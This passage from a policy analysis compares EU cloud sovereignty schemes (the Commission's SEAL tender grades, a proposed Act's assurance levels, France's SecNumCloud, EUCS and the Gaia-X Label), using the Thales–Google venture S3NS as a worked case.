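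This secrecy also limits what the tender shows about the market. Without the losers' names or the prices, outsiders cannot tell whether the SEAL-2 minimum excluded a hyperscaler or none applied, or how large a premium public buyers would pay. The tender does show that at least three European bids could reach SEAL-3 for a demanding customer, which is encouraging for the Act's supporters. But the Commission has specialists that most authorities lack, and the contract is worth about €30 million a year, less than 1% of the €4.5 billion market that the Commission's figures imply for levels 3 and 4. The winners have also not yet had to keep a service running through sanctions or a sudden loss of foreign updates.

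### How S3NS would fare under the Act

S3NS is a French joint venture in which Thales holds a majority stake and Google a minority stake, so on ownership alone it is under EU control. Its SEAL-2 grade, which the Commission defines as "indirect control" by non-EU parties, does not contradict this, because SEAL applies that phrase to technology and operations as well as to companies, and S3NS's dependence on Google is mainly technical.

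S3NS therefore resembles the EU-owned bidder with licensed US software in the tax office example, except that its supplier is also a shareholder. It should qualify at the Act's level 2 if it has the required controls on foreign software.

Whether S3NS would meet Level 3 is harder to predict. Google's shares alone would not disqualify it, but the auditor would have to consider them alongside the technology contract. If Google could block the budget, choose managers or dictate the company's strategy through its role as supplier, the auditor might find third-country control. Otherwise S3NS could pass, and the note in Annex III on joint ventures between EU and foreign companies supports that outcome.

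The migration plan that the Act requires for foreign software could be the hardest part. Under the Commission's guidance, a typical SEAL-2 service would keep running if the foreign supplier cut it off, but it would lose updates and security patches and become less safe with every new flaw that attackers found. S3NS would have to show that it could replace Google's software before the lack of patches became dangerous, which could take years for a platform of that size.

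S3NS would fail level 4 as long as Google controls the software's development. To pass, S3NS would have to take over development itself, because a licence to keep using the code would not be enough. It would then have to maintain a hyperscaler's software with far fewer engineers.

S3NS and Scaleway could end up on the same level under the Act. The Commission put Scaleway one SEAL level above S3NS, partly because SEAL-3 requires that most services come from EU designers and that most software be open source. The Act has no such requirement until level 4. A ministry required to buy at level 3 could choose either company, and the register would not show which one depends on Google.

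Lawmakers could restore the distinction by moving the ban on foreign-controlled software down to level 3. That would please the firms that objected to the award, but it would disqualify European-owned providers that license American software. The Commission's estimate that 226 EU providers could reach level 3 would then probably be too high.

### SecNumCloud and the stalled EU scheme

France faced the same choice earlier. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs SecNumCloud, whose March 2022 version includes protection against non-European law. Providers must have their headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. The rules also restrict what foreign suppliers can access, but do not require European software.

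S3NS obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025, so the French state had accepted the arrangement with Google before the Commission did. Under the Act, France would handle S3NS's application if the company applied in its own name. French officials would be unlikely to reject a structure their own agency had approved, but other countries could object and take the case to the Commission.

The fixed percentages are easier to apply than the Act's broad test of control because a company can calculate in advance whether its shareholders are acceptable. They are also easier to get around, since an investor with a 20% stake and a veto over strategy stays within the limit, and other checks are needed to detect the veto. The Act's auditors would examine such rights directly, but this would create more uncertainty for the provider.

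SecNumCloud also suggests that auditors might be scarce. Gaia-X lists only four approved assessment bodies for it as of May 2024, compared with 501 worldwide for the general security standard ISO 27001, even though France is a large market with an established scheme. If the Act's auditors needed similar skills, smaller countries would probably have to rely on foreign firms, and the ten-year ban on repeat audits would soon leave fewer candidates.

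The same dispute has held up the EU's cloud certification scheme, EUCS. Governments disagreed about the ownership rules in the 2023 draft, which resembled the French ones. A 2024 draft dropped them, but the EU has still not adopted the scheme. When the Commission published its own framework in October 2025, heise online noted that how the framework would relate to EU cloud certification was still undecided.

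The delay to EUCS has already weakened the Gaia-X Label. Gaia-X intended its level 3 cybersecurity checks to follow the "high" level of EUCS. Since that level does not exist, Gaia-X uses the level 2 procedure for both of its levels. The Act would start with a similar gap, which national certificates would have to fill. A German provider with a C5 report and a French provider with a SecNumCloud certificate would then hold the same assurance level after quite different security checks.

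The dispute over EUCS also suggests that the Act could be delayed. Governments could not agree on ownership rules for a voluntary certification scheme, and the Act would make such rules binding on public buyers. Agreement may be easier this time because the Act puts most contracts at levels 1 and 2. A government that wants to keep buying from hyperscalers would therefore have less to lose than under EUCS, which many sectors might have had to follow.

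### Whether Gaia-X is the most advanced forerunner

The table compares the three sets of levels. Its last row applies them to a service like S3NS's, assuming Thales actually controls the company.

| | Gaia-X Label | SEAL | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Voluntary private label | Conditions in the Commission's tender, which other buyers may copy | Binding minimum for public buyers |
| Levels | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
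| Who checks | Level 1: software checks the provider's declarations. Levels 2 and 3: also independent bodies, for about half the criteria | The buyer, from answers and documents that bidders supply | Level 1: the provider, plus an authority for larger firms. Levels 2 to 4: an independent auditor and an authority |
| Foreign control of the provider | Excluded at level 3 | One of several factors; all decision-making centres in the EU at SEAL-4 | Excluded at level 3, except under Article 18, and at level 4 |
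| Foreign software | No rule on origin | Mostly EU-designed services at SEAL-3 | Excluded at level 4 if a foreign party has effective control |
| Foreign hardware | No rule on origin | EU-certified components at SEAL-4 | No effect on the level |
| Practical use | Nine level 3 services in November 2025 | One tender with four winners | None yet |
| A service like S3NS | Level 3 possible | SEAL-2 | Level 3 possible, level 4 not |

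Gaia-X label levels do not correspond to the tender's grades. S3NS had the lowest grade among the tender's winners, but a service like it could reach the top Gaia-X level. Schemes also differ in which owners they allow at "level 3". A Norwegian-owned provider could obtain Gaia-X Label level 3 because Norway is in the EEA. Under the Act, Norway would count as a third country unless the EEA states joined the system or the Commission admitted Norway under Article 18.

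Gaia-X calls itself "the most advanced operational precursor" of the Act's framework. Its label is operational, since providers hold it and customers can search for it. But the French scheme SecNumCloud is more advanced on foreign control, the most disputed question. It has had ownership limits since 2022, and outside assessors check them. Gaia-X itself depends on SecNumCloud, the only standard it recognises for headquarters location and operating autonomy. A large public buyer has also used the Commission's framework to award contracts, but none has used the Gaia-X label this way.

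Gaia-X also claims that its policy rules were a "foundational" input to the Commission's framework. This goes further than the Commission's wording, which names Gaia-X as one of several examples. The two schemes also overlap only in part. Both cover foreign legal orders, data location, security and sustainability. But the Commission gives most weight to the supply chain, including where hardware and software come from, and Gaia-X has no criterion on the origin of either.

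ITdaily reports that Gaia-X was confident of a large overlap between its level 3 label and the Commission's idea of sovereignty. OVHcloud's case supports this, because it had a level 3 label and belonged to a group that reached SEAL-3. But a provider evidently did not need Gaia-X's approval to satisfy the Commission, because Scaleway and STACKIT also reached SEAL-3. Neither was among the first five providers with the label, and Scaleway had left Gaia-X in 2021.

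Gaia-X has a stronger case for its technology. The Commission's officials had to read bidders' answers and documents, whereas software can check a Gaia-X credential. The Commission could adopt the credential format for its register without adopting Gaia-X's levels. It would still need its own auditors to establish who controls a provider, because Gaia-X currently lets providers declare this themselves.
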